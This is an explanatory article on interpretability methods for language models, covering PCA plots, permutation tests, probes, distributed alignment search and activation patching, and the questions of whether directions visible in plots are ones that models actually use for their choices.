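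Apparent clusters can be misleading even in standard examples. Jolliffe and Cadima's introduction to PCA plots 88 fossil teeth, each described by nine measurements, with an apparent cluster in the lower half of the plot. In *Beyond Explained Variance*, Marchetti (2026) reanalysed the same teeth with methods suited to curved data and found a ring without clusters.

An arch or a wave is not always an artefact, though. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), which studies networks trained on nuclear physics, argues that smoothness alone would not produce its plots, because they separate even from odd numbers of protons. A smooth curve would keep neighbouring numbers together. A similar argument about a plot of choices would need a pattern that the ordering of the prompts doesn't predict.

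### What happens with meaningless categories?

Another way to test a pattern is to check whether the same analysis also finds it in nonsense. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* studied the vectors that Google's Gemma model uses to score output tokens, and reported that related concepts form regular shapes. The vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", and categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or their equivalent in more dimensions).

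*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* repeated the analysis with two new sets of words, one of emotions and one of random categories with members such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". Both sets produced similar right angles, and the random categories formed simplices too. A follow-up, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the same shapes after replacing Gemma's vectors with untrained random ones.

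High dimensions explain much of this. The dot product of two random unit vectors in n dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. Gemma's vectors have 2,048 entries, so the standard deviation is about 0.022, and almost any two random vectors are nearly perpendicular. The original analysis also whitened the vectors, rescaling them to have equal variance in every direction. The critics argue that this pushes them even closer to right angles.

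One of the original authors replied in the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. He agreed that the experiments had lacked baselines and described new baselines. When he paired a concept with a random parent, the right angles disappeared, so high dimensions alone could not explain them. Shuffling the vectors among the words preserved the right angles, because every word in the smaller category also belonged to the larger one. When he removed this overlap by estimating the two categories from separate sets of words, the real vectors still gave right angles but the shuffled ones did not. He also objected that the critics had plotted sadness and joy without estimating a vector for joy. With that vector included, the cosine between the two was 0.22.

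The reply supports a narrower claim about right angles, but it gives less support to the claim about simplices. A commenter who drew random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary also obtained simplices, although they lay closer to the centre than those for animals. Finding that simplices lie farther from the centre than simplices from random tokens would be better evidence than their shape.

A linear probe on 2,560 coordinates can perfectly fit any assignment of two labels to as many as 2,561 points, provided the points have no special alignment. A probe trained to predict choices on 500 prompts should therefore separate those prompts perfectly even if the choice labels are assigned at random.

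### What does shuffling the labels test?

A permutation test checks whether a separation could be due to chance. In the original version of the invented model, with ten prompts in each wording, the centres of the two choice groups are √(20² + 2²), or about 20.1 units, apart. The researchers reassign the choice labels at random many times and count how often the centres are at least this far apart. There are 184,756 ways to give each label to ten of the 20 points, and only the original labelling and the same labelling with the two labels swapped put the centres that far apart. The p-value is about 0.00001, although nearly all of the separation comes from A, which the model ignores. It would be just as small for the second model, whose score is 0.5A.

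The test can rule out more explanations if researchers exchange labels only between prompts with the same wording. Here, prompts with the same wording all have the same label, so every shuffle gives a distance of 20.1 and the p-value is 1. The data then provide no evidence of a link between activations and choice beyond the wording. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses a similar restriction in one of its two baselines. One baseline shuffles word vectors across the whole vocabulary, while the other rearranges them only within a small tree of categories, which tests the arrangement separately from the choice of words.

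*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, by Galatolo and Beloucif, used unrestricted shuffles for its plots of chosen and rejected responses. It also tested the separation in nine combinations of three datasets and three model families. The difference on PC1 was significant at the 0.05 level in eight of the nine. A test on the full activations, with 250 responses per group and 200 permutations, found a difference in eight, one of them borderline at p = 0.050.

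The size of the difference is harder to interpret. Galatolo and Beloucif report a Cohen's d (the distance between two groups relative to their spread) of 2.63 to 3.75 and call the separation "very substantial". With values that high, a classifier could be right about 91% to 97% of the time for two normal distributions on a single axis, but their linear probes were right only 58% to 80% of the time.

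The d is probably so large because it was computed over thousands of coordinates, though the paper does not give the formula. If d is the distance between the centres divided by the typical spread of one coordinate, tiny differences across coordinates add up. With 250 responses per group and 2,560 coordinates, sampling noise alone would put the centres about √(2 × 2560/250) ≈ 4.5 spreads apart, so the usual convention that a d above 0.8 is large would not apply.

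Response length is the most obvious confound. The probes were most accurate on Nectar, at 75% to 80%, where the chosen and rejected responses in misclassified pairs differed in length. On the other two datasets, the errors were concentrated in pairs of similar length. Galatolo and Beloucif suggest that such pairs are the most subjective, but a probe that detected length would also fail on them. They propose training on a length-controlled subset in future work.

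Llama 2 can't have memorised Nectar's labels because it came out four months before Nectar, yet probes on its activations still reached 78.3%. This makes it more plausible that the activations encode some general property of the responses, but that property could still be length.

Some of the results fit the preference interpretation better. The distance between the centres grew by up to 40% after training on instructions and preferences, which we would expect if that training organised responses by quality. But probe accuracy usually changed by less than three percentage points, and the distance would also have grown if training had made the activations larger.

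The study's most useful evidence about whether the models use the difference comes from asking them to judge the responses themselves. Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model, agreed with the labels between 49.6% and 50.2% of the time, which is chance, while probes on its activations reached 58% to 75%. Its activations contained information about the labels that it apparently did not use in its judgments. This may be partly because such a small model has trouble following instructions to judge. The largest model, Qwen 3 14B, agreed with the labels 89.9% of the time on Nectar but only 47.2% of the time on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harm.

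### Controls that exclude more

Matched prompt pairs have the same wording except for one change that reverses the choice. Subtracting one activation from the other removes every property that affects both activations equally, such as A in the invented model. It doesn't remove the effect of the changed wording, and the "Banana" experiment shows that interactions can also remain.

The order and label swaps described earlier can rule out position and answer letter as explanations, but not length or topic, which the swaps don't change.

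Researchers can fit the components or the probe to choices about one topic, such as money, and test them on choices about another, such as food. This rules out vocabulary that predicts the choice in only one topic. A random split of the prompts is a weaker test because the same words appear in both the training and test sets. But holding out topics does not rule out a confound that occurs in every topic, such as a longer description for the better option.

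Researchers can measure how much of the choice is predictable from the text by using a separate text encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector and has no part in making the choice. They give the encoder the same prompts and train the same kind of probe on its vectors, as Gilg and colleagues do for their direction in Gemma. If this probe predicts the language model's choices as well as the original probe, the original probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model evaluates the options internally. If it does worse, the language model's activations contain something that the encoder's vectors don't, but this may only be a richer description of the options.

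An untrained network with the same architecture as the model but random weights still gives different tokens different vectors and mixes them through attention, so it can separate prompts by wording. If its activations separate as clearly as the trained model's, differences in the input are enough to explain the plot. If they don't, the separation depends on something the model learned, which could be how to recognise sentiment or topic rather than how to evaluate options.

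### Why early separation points to the prompt

In the plots of time preference, the choices were already separable after the first layer, at a token that is the same in every prompt. Before that layer, the token's vector is identical in every prompt, apart from any information about position that some models add. The first attention block then adds a weighted combination of information from earlier tokens. A single attention head, one of several that work in parallel, contributes

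Σⱼ aⱼ W eⱼ

where eⱼ is the vector that token j starts with, aⱼ is the attention it receives and W is a fixed matrix. (This leaves out a rescaling step.) At this stage the model has not yet combined the earlier tokens with each other, so the result mostly reflects which tokens the prompt contains and where they are.

That is enough to separate prompts that mention "months" from prompts that mention "decades", but probably not to evaluate two rewards. To do that, the model would have to combine digits into amounts, match each amount to its delay and compare the results.

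The model may still use a difference that separates its activations in early layers. Later layers could apply a crude rule to it, such as picking the first option whenever the word "months" appears. The model may also evaluate the options later, but the early separation makes that evaluation hard to see. Suppose the invented model has A after its first layer and computes B only in a later layer. The two clusters are 20 units apart before it computes B and 20.1 units apart afterward, so the computation that determines the choice increases the distance by about 0.5%.

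## Can a model rely on a direction that the plot does not show?

In the balanced version of the invented model, where each wording leads to each option equally often, the clusters along PC1 no longer match the choices. A still has variance 100 and B variance 1, but their covariance is now 0. PC1 is therefore the A axis and explains 100/101, or 99%, of the variance, even though the choice depends entirely on B.

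PC2 would reveal B here, but only because the model has two coordinates. If we added three coordinates that the output ignores, with variances of 16, 9 and 4, B would be PC5 and would not appear in a plot of the first two or three components.

### Variance and use are different quantities

Suppose the choice score is a linear function of the activation, w · x. Moving the activation a distance δ along component vₖ then changes the score by δ(w · vₖ). The coordinates on different components are uncorrelated, so the variance of the score is a sum over components:

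variance of the score = Σₖ (w · vₖ)² λₖ

The variance of the activations along component k is λₖ, and (w · vₖ)² measures how strongly the output responds to that component. Of these two quantities, PCA computes only λₖ. In the invented model, w is (0, 5), so A contributes 0² × 100 = 0 to the variance of the score and B contributes 5² × 1 = 25, which is all of that variance. If the score were 0.1A + 5B, A would contribute 1 and B would still contribute 25. PC1 would then explain 99% of the variance in the activations but about 4% of the variance in the score.

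The later layers of a real model are not linear, so the formula holds only approximately and for small changes, but the distinction remains. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "behavioural null-space" for the changes to a layer's activations that leave the output the same. In the invented model, every change along A, however large, is in the behavioural null-space.

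### Two features, computed equally well

To test whether trained networks behave like this, researchers need a network whose computation they already know. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a list of zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining inputs were noise.

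Each feature had its own output, a linear function of the 64 units in the last hidden layer. The networks reached perfect accuracy on both features with new inputs, so both mattered equally to their behaviour. The researchers used linear regression to predict the 64 activations from each feature's value and so measure that feature's share of the variance. *Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature around 5%.

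A plot of the first two components shows two clusters, which match the easy feature exactly, and the hard feature has no visible effect. When the researchers kept only those two components of the activations, the network's accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four components. Training a network on more easy features pushed the hard one into still later components. t-SNE, a non-linear method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, worked better with one easy feature but also failed when there were enough of them.

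The network does use the small difference. Lampinen and colleagues measured the average change in the activations when a feature was present, then added or subtracted multiples of it. This reversed the network's answer about that feature for every input and left the other answer unchanged, except when they made extremely large changes along the hard feature's direction. Reversing the hard answer took a much smaller change than reversing the easy one. Like the hard feature, B varies little, but a small change to it is enough to reverse the choice.

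### Why some features get more variance

Learning order partly explains the gap in variance between the easy and hard features. The networks learned the easy feature almost immediately, and its variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while they were learning the hard one. Training on the hard feature first reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

The rest of the gap seems to come from the number of ways to compute a hard feature. A network can work out whether exactly one of two inputs is on by checking "either but not both", or by checking "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". These methods produce different activations, so the variance spreads over several intermediate quantities. Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured the variance explained by every pattern of the relevant inputs, not just by the final answer. By this measure, the gap disappeared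 in networks that had learned the hard feature first, but remained large in networks that had learned both features together.

Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. The researchers suggest that networks learn rare features later, but some of the difference is arithmetic, because a gap of a given size contributes less variance when the split is uneven. If the test examples had the same balance as the training examples, a rare feature would explain only 36% as much variance as one present in half the examples, even if its two values lay just as far apart.

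Transformers, the architecture behind language models, showed related patterns. In one experiment, they processed English sentences and answered several questions about each. Near the output, features with many possible answers, such as which noun was the subject, explained far more variance than features with only two, such as whether the noun was plural. This matters for plots of choices because a choice between two options has only two values, while the sums and delays in the prompts can have many.

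The pattern has exceptions. One type of image network gave more variance to an object's shape than to its colour, although colour was easier to learn. Some simple networks gave slightly more variance to the hard feature under particular training settings. All of these networks were small and trained on artificial tasks. An evaluation that combines an amount, a delay and a context is probably harder to compute than whether the prompt mentions months, so it might well get little variance in a language model, but the experiments did not test this.

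### Is it wrong to go by variance?

It takes a larger change to reverse the network's answer about a feature with more variance, and later learning tends to rely on that feature more. Lampinen and colleagues accept in their follow-up that these differences are real, but they worry about the conclusions that researchers draw from them. Researchers who study whatever varies most may find features that the network does use but overlook others that matter just as much, which Lampinen and colleagues call a "streetlight effect".

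Ignoring variance doesn't solve the problem. Rescaling A and B to have equal variance would give every direction in the invented model the same variance, so PCA could not rank them. In the small networks, two outputs can depend linearly on at most two of the 64 dimensions in the last hidden layer. The other 62 have no effect on the answers, so weighting all dimensions equally would mostly show variation that the network does not use.

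### How well does PCA find a variable that a model uses?

Researchers can compare PCA with supervised methods in a language model by using each to look for the subspace (the span of one or more directions) that carries a variable the model probably computes. They then replace the part of the activation in that subspace with the corresponding part from another prompt and check whether the answer changes as it should.

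Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this in *RAVEL* for facts about cities, people and other entities. If a subspace encodes a city's continent, replacing its value for Paris with its value for Tokyo should change the model's answer for Paris's continent to Asia, but its answer for the language spoken there should still be French. The score averages the percentage of cases where the intended fact changes and the percentage where the other facts stay the same. Replacing nothing or replacing everything would score about 50, because either no facts would change or all of them would.

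To use PCA, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the fact from all the components and kept the ones it gave enough weight. The best method on Llama2-7B was a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts directions, without starting from the components, until replacing the values along them has the intended effects.

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included the city facts in a broader benchmark and added multiple-choice questions. They hypothesised that a model first finds the correct answer's position in the list, then retrieves the label at that position. If the correct answer is fourth in one prompt and second in another, replacing the first prompt's position with the other's should make the model answer the first prompt with the label of its second option. The score is the percentage of replacements after which the model's answer matches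 the prediction. The table gives the average over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable and model | DAS | Selected coordinates | Selected principal components | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, object colours, Gemma-2 2B | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 44 (77) |
| Answer position, object colours, Llama-3.1 8B | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 46 (68) |
| Answer position, school science, Gemma-2 2B | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 43 (74) |
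| Answer position, school science, Llama-3.1 8B | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 47 (72) |
| Continent of a city, Gemma-2 2B | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 48 (62) |
| Continent of a city, Llama-3.1 8B | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 53 (62) |

The column for principal components is more favourable to PCA than a projection plot is, because Mueller and colleagues trained a filter to select whichever components gave the best score, including ones with little variance, rather than taking the first two. Even so, the components were usually no better than the model's original coordinates. A filter can only keep or drop a whole component, so if a component mixes two properties, as PC1 mixed A and B in the first version of the invented model, replacing it changes both.

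PCA did worst on the questions about object colours. Mueller and colleagues suspect this is because there were only about 100 examples. That is plausible, since 100 centred activations vary in at most 99 independent directions, out of thousands. The results on the science questions also support this explanation, since there were thousands of examples and the principal components matched or slightly beat the original coordinates.

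DAS has an advantage because it trains its directions on the same kind of score that the benchmark reports. Its lead shows that better linear subspaces exist than the ones PCA finds, but it doesn't show that researchers could find them without a hypothesis about what the model computes.

Later results suggest that part of the problem is the search for a single set of directions that works everywhere. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods substantially improved results on this part of the benchmark. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the activations into thousands of regions, each with its own centre and ten directions of local variation. They did this without labels, then trained a filter to select among the centres and directions. The method beat the published PCA scores in seven of eight comparisons,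 such as 85.7 to 70.0 on continents in Gemma. It also beat DAS on continents in both models, but by at most 1.5 points.

When Shafran and colleagues kept only the centres of the regions, the scores for city facts in Gemma barely changed, but the score for answer position fell from 80 to 39. Gemma's use of position therefore depended on differences within regions, which would be easy to overlook in a plot of well-separated clusters.

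Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, tested whether unsupervised methods put a variable into a single subspace. They divided the activations of GPT-2 Small into subspaces and replaced the values in each one in turn. They measured how unequal the effects were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every subspace has the same effect and approaches 1 when one subspace has all of it. Over five tests with known mechanisms, random subspaces averaged 0.21 and principal components 0.32 or 0.38, depending on how the researchers grouped them. Their own method, which looks for subspaces where each activation has a close neighbour, averaged 0.71. PCA concentrated the effects more than random subspaces did, but it usually spread a variable over several subspaces.

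### What to do when no clusters appear

A plot without clusters does set a limit on how far apart the choices can be. Suppose the model picks each option half the time, and the two groups of activations have the same mean on PC1 and on PC2. Let d be the distance between their means in the full space. The gap alone contributes d²/4 to the variance along the line between the means. This line is perpendicular to PC1 and PC2, so the variance along it cannot exceed λ₃, the variance of PC3. Therefore

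d ≤ 2√λ₃

In the invented model, the corresponding limit for a plot of PC1 alone is 2√λ₂ = 2. The means of the two choices are exactly 2 apart, which is enough to determine every choice. The absence of clusters shows that the difference between choices is small relative to the main variation in these prompts, at this layer and position. It is not evidence that the model ignores the difference, or even that the choice is hard to decode. In one of Rios-Sialer and colleagues' datasets, PCA showed nothing although a probe reached 99.2% accuracy.

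With few prompts, looking at further components is a safer next step than training a probe, because a probe on 2,560 coordinates could fit any labels. Researchers can test whether the choices differ on each of, for example, the first 20 components. At the 0.05 level, one of the 20 would appear to differ by chance on average, so they should use a stricter threshold and confirm the result on new prompts.

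With many prompts, a probe is better, since the relevant direction may combine several components or explain little of the variance. The probe should use the full activations if possible. A common shortcut is to keep only enough components to explain 95% of the variance, but in the invented model this would keep A and discard B.

A probe is also most informative when the prompts are balanced. In the first version of the invented model, a probe could predict the choice from A alone. With balanced prompts, A does not predict the choice, so a least-squares probe gives it a weight of 0 and uses only B. The balancing that removed the match between clusters and choices also lets the probe find the direction that matters.

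If a linear probe fails as well, the information may be at another layer or position, or in a form that the probe cannot read. Suppose a model picks the first option when two coordinates have the same sign and the second when the signs differ. The four possible activations are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). No linear probe can classify more than three of them correctly, although a later layer could easily compute the choice. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a system compute with encrypted data without ever holding the information in a readable form.

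Mueller and colleagues studied two-digit addition, and no method reliably found a variable for carrying the one. They suggest that the models may have no such variable or may represent it non-linearly.

The direction researchers change also limits what an intervention can show. If they changed only PC1 in the balanced version of the invented model, the model's choice would never change. They could correctly conclude that the model does not use PC1, but they would learn nothing about B until they tested it.

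## How does activation patching test whether a direction is used?

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the second run's output changes. The second run's prompt stays the same, so any change in its output must come from the copied values. On a projection plot, this amounts to moving one dot to the position of another and checking whether the model's choice changes to match.

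### Three runs of the model

Activation patching needs two nearly identical prompts that lead to different choices. For example, an open model might pick $9,000 over a car, but the car over $1,000. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) divides the experiment into three runs.

1. Clean run: give the model the $9,000 prompt and store its activations.
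2. Corrupted run: give it the $1,000 prompt and record the output.
3. Patched run: give it the $1,000 prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and position with the stored one. The later layers then compute from the replacement.

The names "clean" and "corrupted" come from tasks with a correct answer, where the corrupted prompt no longer leads to that answer. When the model chooses between two options by preference, there is no correct answer, so researchers can call either prompt clean.

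Researchers usually report the effect as a share of the difference between the two ordinary runs:

effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

LD is the logit difference, here the logit of the money's label minus the logit of the car's label. If it is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the effect is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it reproduced the clean logit difference. A negative effect means the patch pushed the model further towards the car.

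A single patch is weak evidence of where the computation happens, so researchers sweep across layers, positions and prompt pairs (*PatchLens*, 2026). In the first layers, only patches at the tokens of the sum should have much effect, because the rest of the text is the same in both prompts. After the last layer, the logits depend only on the vector at the final position, so replacing it gives an effect of 1 in any model. A large effect there is not evidence of a preference, because the patched vector carries the results of everything the model computed earlier in the clean run.

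### Restoring a choice and breaking it

Denoising patches an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the clean behaviour. Noising patches an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to test whether the activation it overwrites was necessary to maintain that behaviour.

The two can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show with two simple circuits in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Suppose components P and Q each produce a signal in favour of the money, and both signals are missing in the corrupted run.

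- If the model needs both signals to pick the money, denoising P alone has no effect, because Q's signal is still missing. Noising P alone is enough to break the choice.
- If either signal is enough, denoising P alone restores the choice. Noising P alone has no effect, because Q still provides its signal.

*PatchLens* therefore overstates its result when it concludes from an unchanged output that the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere". P may contain only part of the information the model needs, or Q may contain a copy of the information in P.

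When a model chooses between two options, whether a patch tests sufficiency or necessity also depends on which choice researchers want to explain. Copying the $9,000 activation into the $1,000 run tests whether that activation is sufficient for picking the money. The same patch tests whether the activation it overwrites was necessary for picking the car. Researchers also need to copy the $1,000 activation into the $9,000 run to test both sufficiency and necessity for either choice.

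### Patching only the direction

Replacing the whole residual stream vector in a model like Qwen3-4B changes 2,560 numbers at once. If the model's choice changes, something in that vector affects the choice, but it may not be the direction in the plot. Patching a whole attention block or MLP, as Rios-Sialer and colleagues did to study choices between sooner and later rewards, has the same limitation.

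To test a direction, researchers change only the part of the activation that lies along it. If h is the activation in the current run, s is the source activation from the other run and v is the unit vector, the patched activation is

h' = h + ((s − h) · v) v

The coordinate of h' along v is h · v + (s − h) · v = s · v, which matches the source. Everything perpendicular to v keeps its value from the current run. If v is PC1, the dot for h moves parallel to the PC1 axis until its PC1 coordinate matches that of the dot for s. The mean that PCA subtracts doesn't affect the result because it cancels in s − h. The arbitrary sign of the component doesn't matter either, because replacing v with −v leaves h' unchanged.

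Patching a whole vector and patching a direction can give very different results. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 2B questions about entities such as video games, using either a common name or a rare alias. Accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. Copying the whole residual stream vector from the common-name prompt into the alias prompt recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the value of one feature, which earlier research had linked to familiar entities, changed accuracy by −0.2 points, so that feature did not carry the information the model needed.

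Che and Li also tested a direction both ways, using coordinates from natural prompts. The direction was the difference between a model's mean activations for known and unknown entities, and they measured how often the model declined to answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the coordinate from questions about unknown entities into questions about known ones produced 89% of the natural difference in refusal rate, while the reverse patch removed only 7%. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%.

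If the output were a linear function of the activation, w · x, the two patches would change it by equal and opposite amounts, ±((s − h) · v)(w · v). The gap therefore suggests something non-linear later in the model. Llama's results resemble the circuit in which either signal is enough, and Gemma's resemble the one that needs both. Declining is also a yes-or-no outcome, so some of the gap may come from questions where the model was already close to switching.

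### Which coordinate did the work?

In the invented model, suppose h = (10, 1), which has a score of 5, and s = (−10, −1), which has a score of −5. PC1 is v = (10, 1)/√101. The difference s − h is (−20, −2), and its dot product with v is −202/√101. Multiplying that by v gives (−20, −2), the whole difference. Adding it to h gives h' = (−10, −1), so the score changes from 5 to −5.

Patching B alone gives (10, −1), which also scores −5. Patching A alone gives (−10, 1), and the score stays at 5. The normalised effect is 1 for both PC1 and B, and 0 for A. Researchers who tested only PC1 would conclude that the model uses the direction in their plot, even though that direction is almost entirely A.

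The patch along PC1 would give the same result in the second model, whose score is 0.5A. Patching along A and B separately would distinguish the two models, but in a real model nobody knows in advance which axes to try. Researchers can instead use the balanced prompts described earlier. The table shows the invented model's score after a patch into (10, 1), with PC1 still taken from the original plot.

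| Source activation | What differs from (10, 1) | Score after patching PC1 | Score after patching A | Score after patching B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−10, −1) | wording and choice | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| (10, −1) | choice only | 4.90 | 5 | −5 |
| (−10, 1) | wording only | −4.90 | 5 | 5 |

When only the choice differs, patching PC1 produces about 1% of the full effect. When only the wording differs, patching PC1 reverses the choice, even though the model picks the same option in both prompts. The choice reverses because PC1 contains a little of B, so matching a difference of 20 units in A along PC1 also lowers B by almost 2 units, which is enough to change its sign. Patching B gives the right answer in every row.

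We can also use the balanced prompts to find a better direction to test. The mean activation is (0, 1) when the model picks the first option and (0, −1) when it picks the second, so the difference between the means lies along B.

### Learning which direction to patch

PCA picks a direction before any patching, whereas DAS learns one from the results of patches. DAS beat PCA in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS, which has five steps.

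1. Write the hypothesis as a small program with an intermediate variable, such as which option is better.
2. Choose a layer, a position and a number of dimensions k, and start from some rotation of the activation space.
3. For a pair of prompts, rotate both activations, replace the first k coordinates of one with those of the other, rotate back and run the later layers.
4. Use the program to work out what the model should answer if the variable had taken its value from the source prompt.
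5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that this answer becomes more probable. The model's own weights stay fixed.

With k = 1, this amounts to learning v in the formula for h'. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patches that produce the predicted answer.

Geiger and colleagues show why the rotation matters with a network that should output "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. The network rotates the inputs by 20°, so each of its two neurons mixes them, and it outputs "true" if the neurons sum to more than 1.8. Inputs of 0 and 1 give neuron values of −0.34 and 0.94, while inputs of 1 and 1 give 0.60 and 1.28. Copying 0.60 into the first neuron during the run on 0 and 1 gives a sum of 1.54, so the output stays "false". After a rotation that undoes the 20° turn, the first coordinate equals the first input. Copying that coordinate instead raises the sum of the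 neurons to 1.88, and the output becomes "true".

DAS results also depend on the prompt pairs. In the invented model, many directions, including PC1, pass the test if it uses only the two original activations. With all four combinations of wording and choice, the patched B must take the sign of the source's B for every pair, and only directions within about 3° of the B axis meet this condition.

In a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, DAS reached 100% accuracy, while the best search through groups of neurons reached 60%. Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS could not raise accuracy in small networks, but it could in networks whose hidden layer was far larger than the input. High accuracy is therefore more convincing when it holds on new pairs and when the same search fails on an untrained network.

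In another experiment, they trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that behaved perfectly as a variable for whether one word implies the other. A second search inside that subspace then split it into representations of the two words, with an accuracy of 97% to 98%. So the subspace held the two words, from which the relation could be worked out. Research on preferences faces the same risk, because a subspace that behaves like "the money is better than the car" might contain only descriptions of the money and the car, which later layers compare.

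Researchers using DAS must choose the number of dimensions, k, themselves, usually by trying several values. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes Boundless DAS, a version that learns k along with the rotation.

### Why 17 became 15

In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-4B for an integer from 1 to 30, a task with no single right answer, and traced a change in its choice through the model. They use "preference" to mean only that the model gives some valid answers more probability than others, so their results don't concern evaluation in the stricter sense.

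Huang and Liu began their main experiment by editing a single neuron. Given the prompt "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]", the model gave 17 about 60% of the probability among the valid numbers and 15 about 40%. At the last token before the answer, they raised the activation of one MLP neuron in layer 29 (the layers are numbered 0 to 35) from −9.86 to −8.04. A neuron's activation scales a fixed vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream, so the edit moved the residual stream along one direction. The probabilities became 49% for 17 and 51% for 15, and the model answered 15. An edit of matched size to another neuron in the same layer left the answer at 17.

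Qwen writes these numbers one digit at a time, and both answers begin with 1. Huang and Liu ended the edit before the model processed that 1. Any effect on the second digit therefore had to pass through the key and value that each later attention block had stored for the edited token. The key helps determine how much attention the token receives, and the value is the information it passes on.

Huang and Liu copied keys, values and attention head outputs between runs. They measured the log probability of 7 as the second digit minus that of 5, which equals the difference between the two digits' logits.

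| Run | What the patch replaced | Logit difference, 7 minus 5 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | nothing | 0.390 | 17 |
| Edited | nothing | −0.030 | 15 |
| Unedited | keys and values in layers 32 and 33, from the edited run | 0.104 | 17 |
| Edited | keys and values in layers 32 and 33, from the unedited run | 0.257 | 17 |
| Edited | output of head 26 in layer 33 | 0.123 | 17 |
| Edited | outputs of the other 31 heads in layer 33 | 0.004 | 17 |

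For the last two rows, Huang and Liu took the replacement outputs from an edited run in which they had restored the unedited values in layers 32 and 33.

Patching the keys and values moved the logit difference by about 68% of the original gap in both directions. But only the patch into the edited run changed the answer, because that run's logit difference started very close to zero and the unedited run's did not. Someone who looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that these layers were necessary for the answer 15 but contributed almost nothing to producing it.

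The answer is no better for identifying the important head, because replacing head 26 restored 17 and so did replacing all the other heads. The two replacements had almost the same immediate effect on the logit difference, 0.022 and 0.023, but their final effects were 0.153 and 0.034. Huang and Liu then repeated both patches while holding the outputs of the last two MLPs at their values from the edited run. The final effects became 0.033 and 0.031, shrinking the gap from 0.119 to 0.0025. Most of the original gap had therefore come from how those MLPs responded to the heads.

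The path recurred under new wordings more reliably than the change of answer. Huang and Liu had selected the original prompt because it was the only one of 18 in which an edit changed the most probable number, and it began unusually close to a tie. With "Select a single integer from 1 through 30, inclusive", the edit lowered the logit difference only from 10.93 to 10.57. Patching head 26 still had an effect in the expected direction, but the answer stayed 17.

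They next fixed the neuron, the head and the size of the edit, and wrote twelve more wordings of the prompt. A wording qualified only if the unedited model answered 17 and certain other conditions were met. One qualified. Of the rest, five produced 15, three produced other numbers and three produced no answer within the token limit. As before, holding the last MLPs fixed in the qualifying prompt closed most of the gap between the heads, reducing it from 0.147 to 0.010, and the answer stayed at 17. This supports the finding about the later MLPs in one more context, but it doesn't show how common the path is.

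None of these experiments shows that the neuron explains the model's ordinary choices, because the edit imposed the change. Huang and Liu tested this by copying the neuron's natural value between ordinary requests and requests to make every number equally likely. Overall, this reduced the distance between the two output distributions by only 0.9%, although a minority of patches had sizeable effects. In another comparison, with requests for a random number, copying the whole residual stream vector at layer 29 reduced the distance by 42%, while copying the neuron's value alone increased it by 6%. Editing the neuron can change the model's choice, but the neuron accounts for little of the difference that these instructions normally make.

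### Choosing a metric

Much of the current advice on patching comes from Zhang and Nanda and from Heimersheim and Nanda. Both papers recommend the logit difference between two answers as the main metric. It changes smoothly and is unaffected by anything that raises both answers' logits equally, such as a component that makes the model more likely to answer with a label at all. Probabilities distort the size of an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

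Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also miss components that lower an answer's score. Zhang and Nanda studied sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Two attention heads are known to lower the correct name's score. The corrupted prompt had already reduced that name's probability to 0.03, so a patch could lower it by at most 0.03 more. Measuring probability detected only one of the two heads, while measuring the logit difference detected both.

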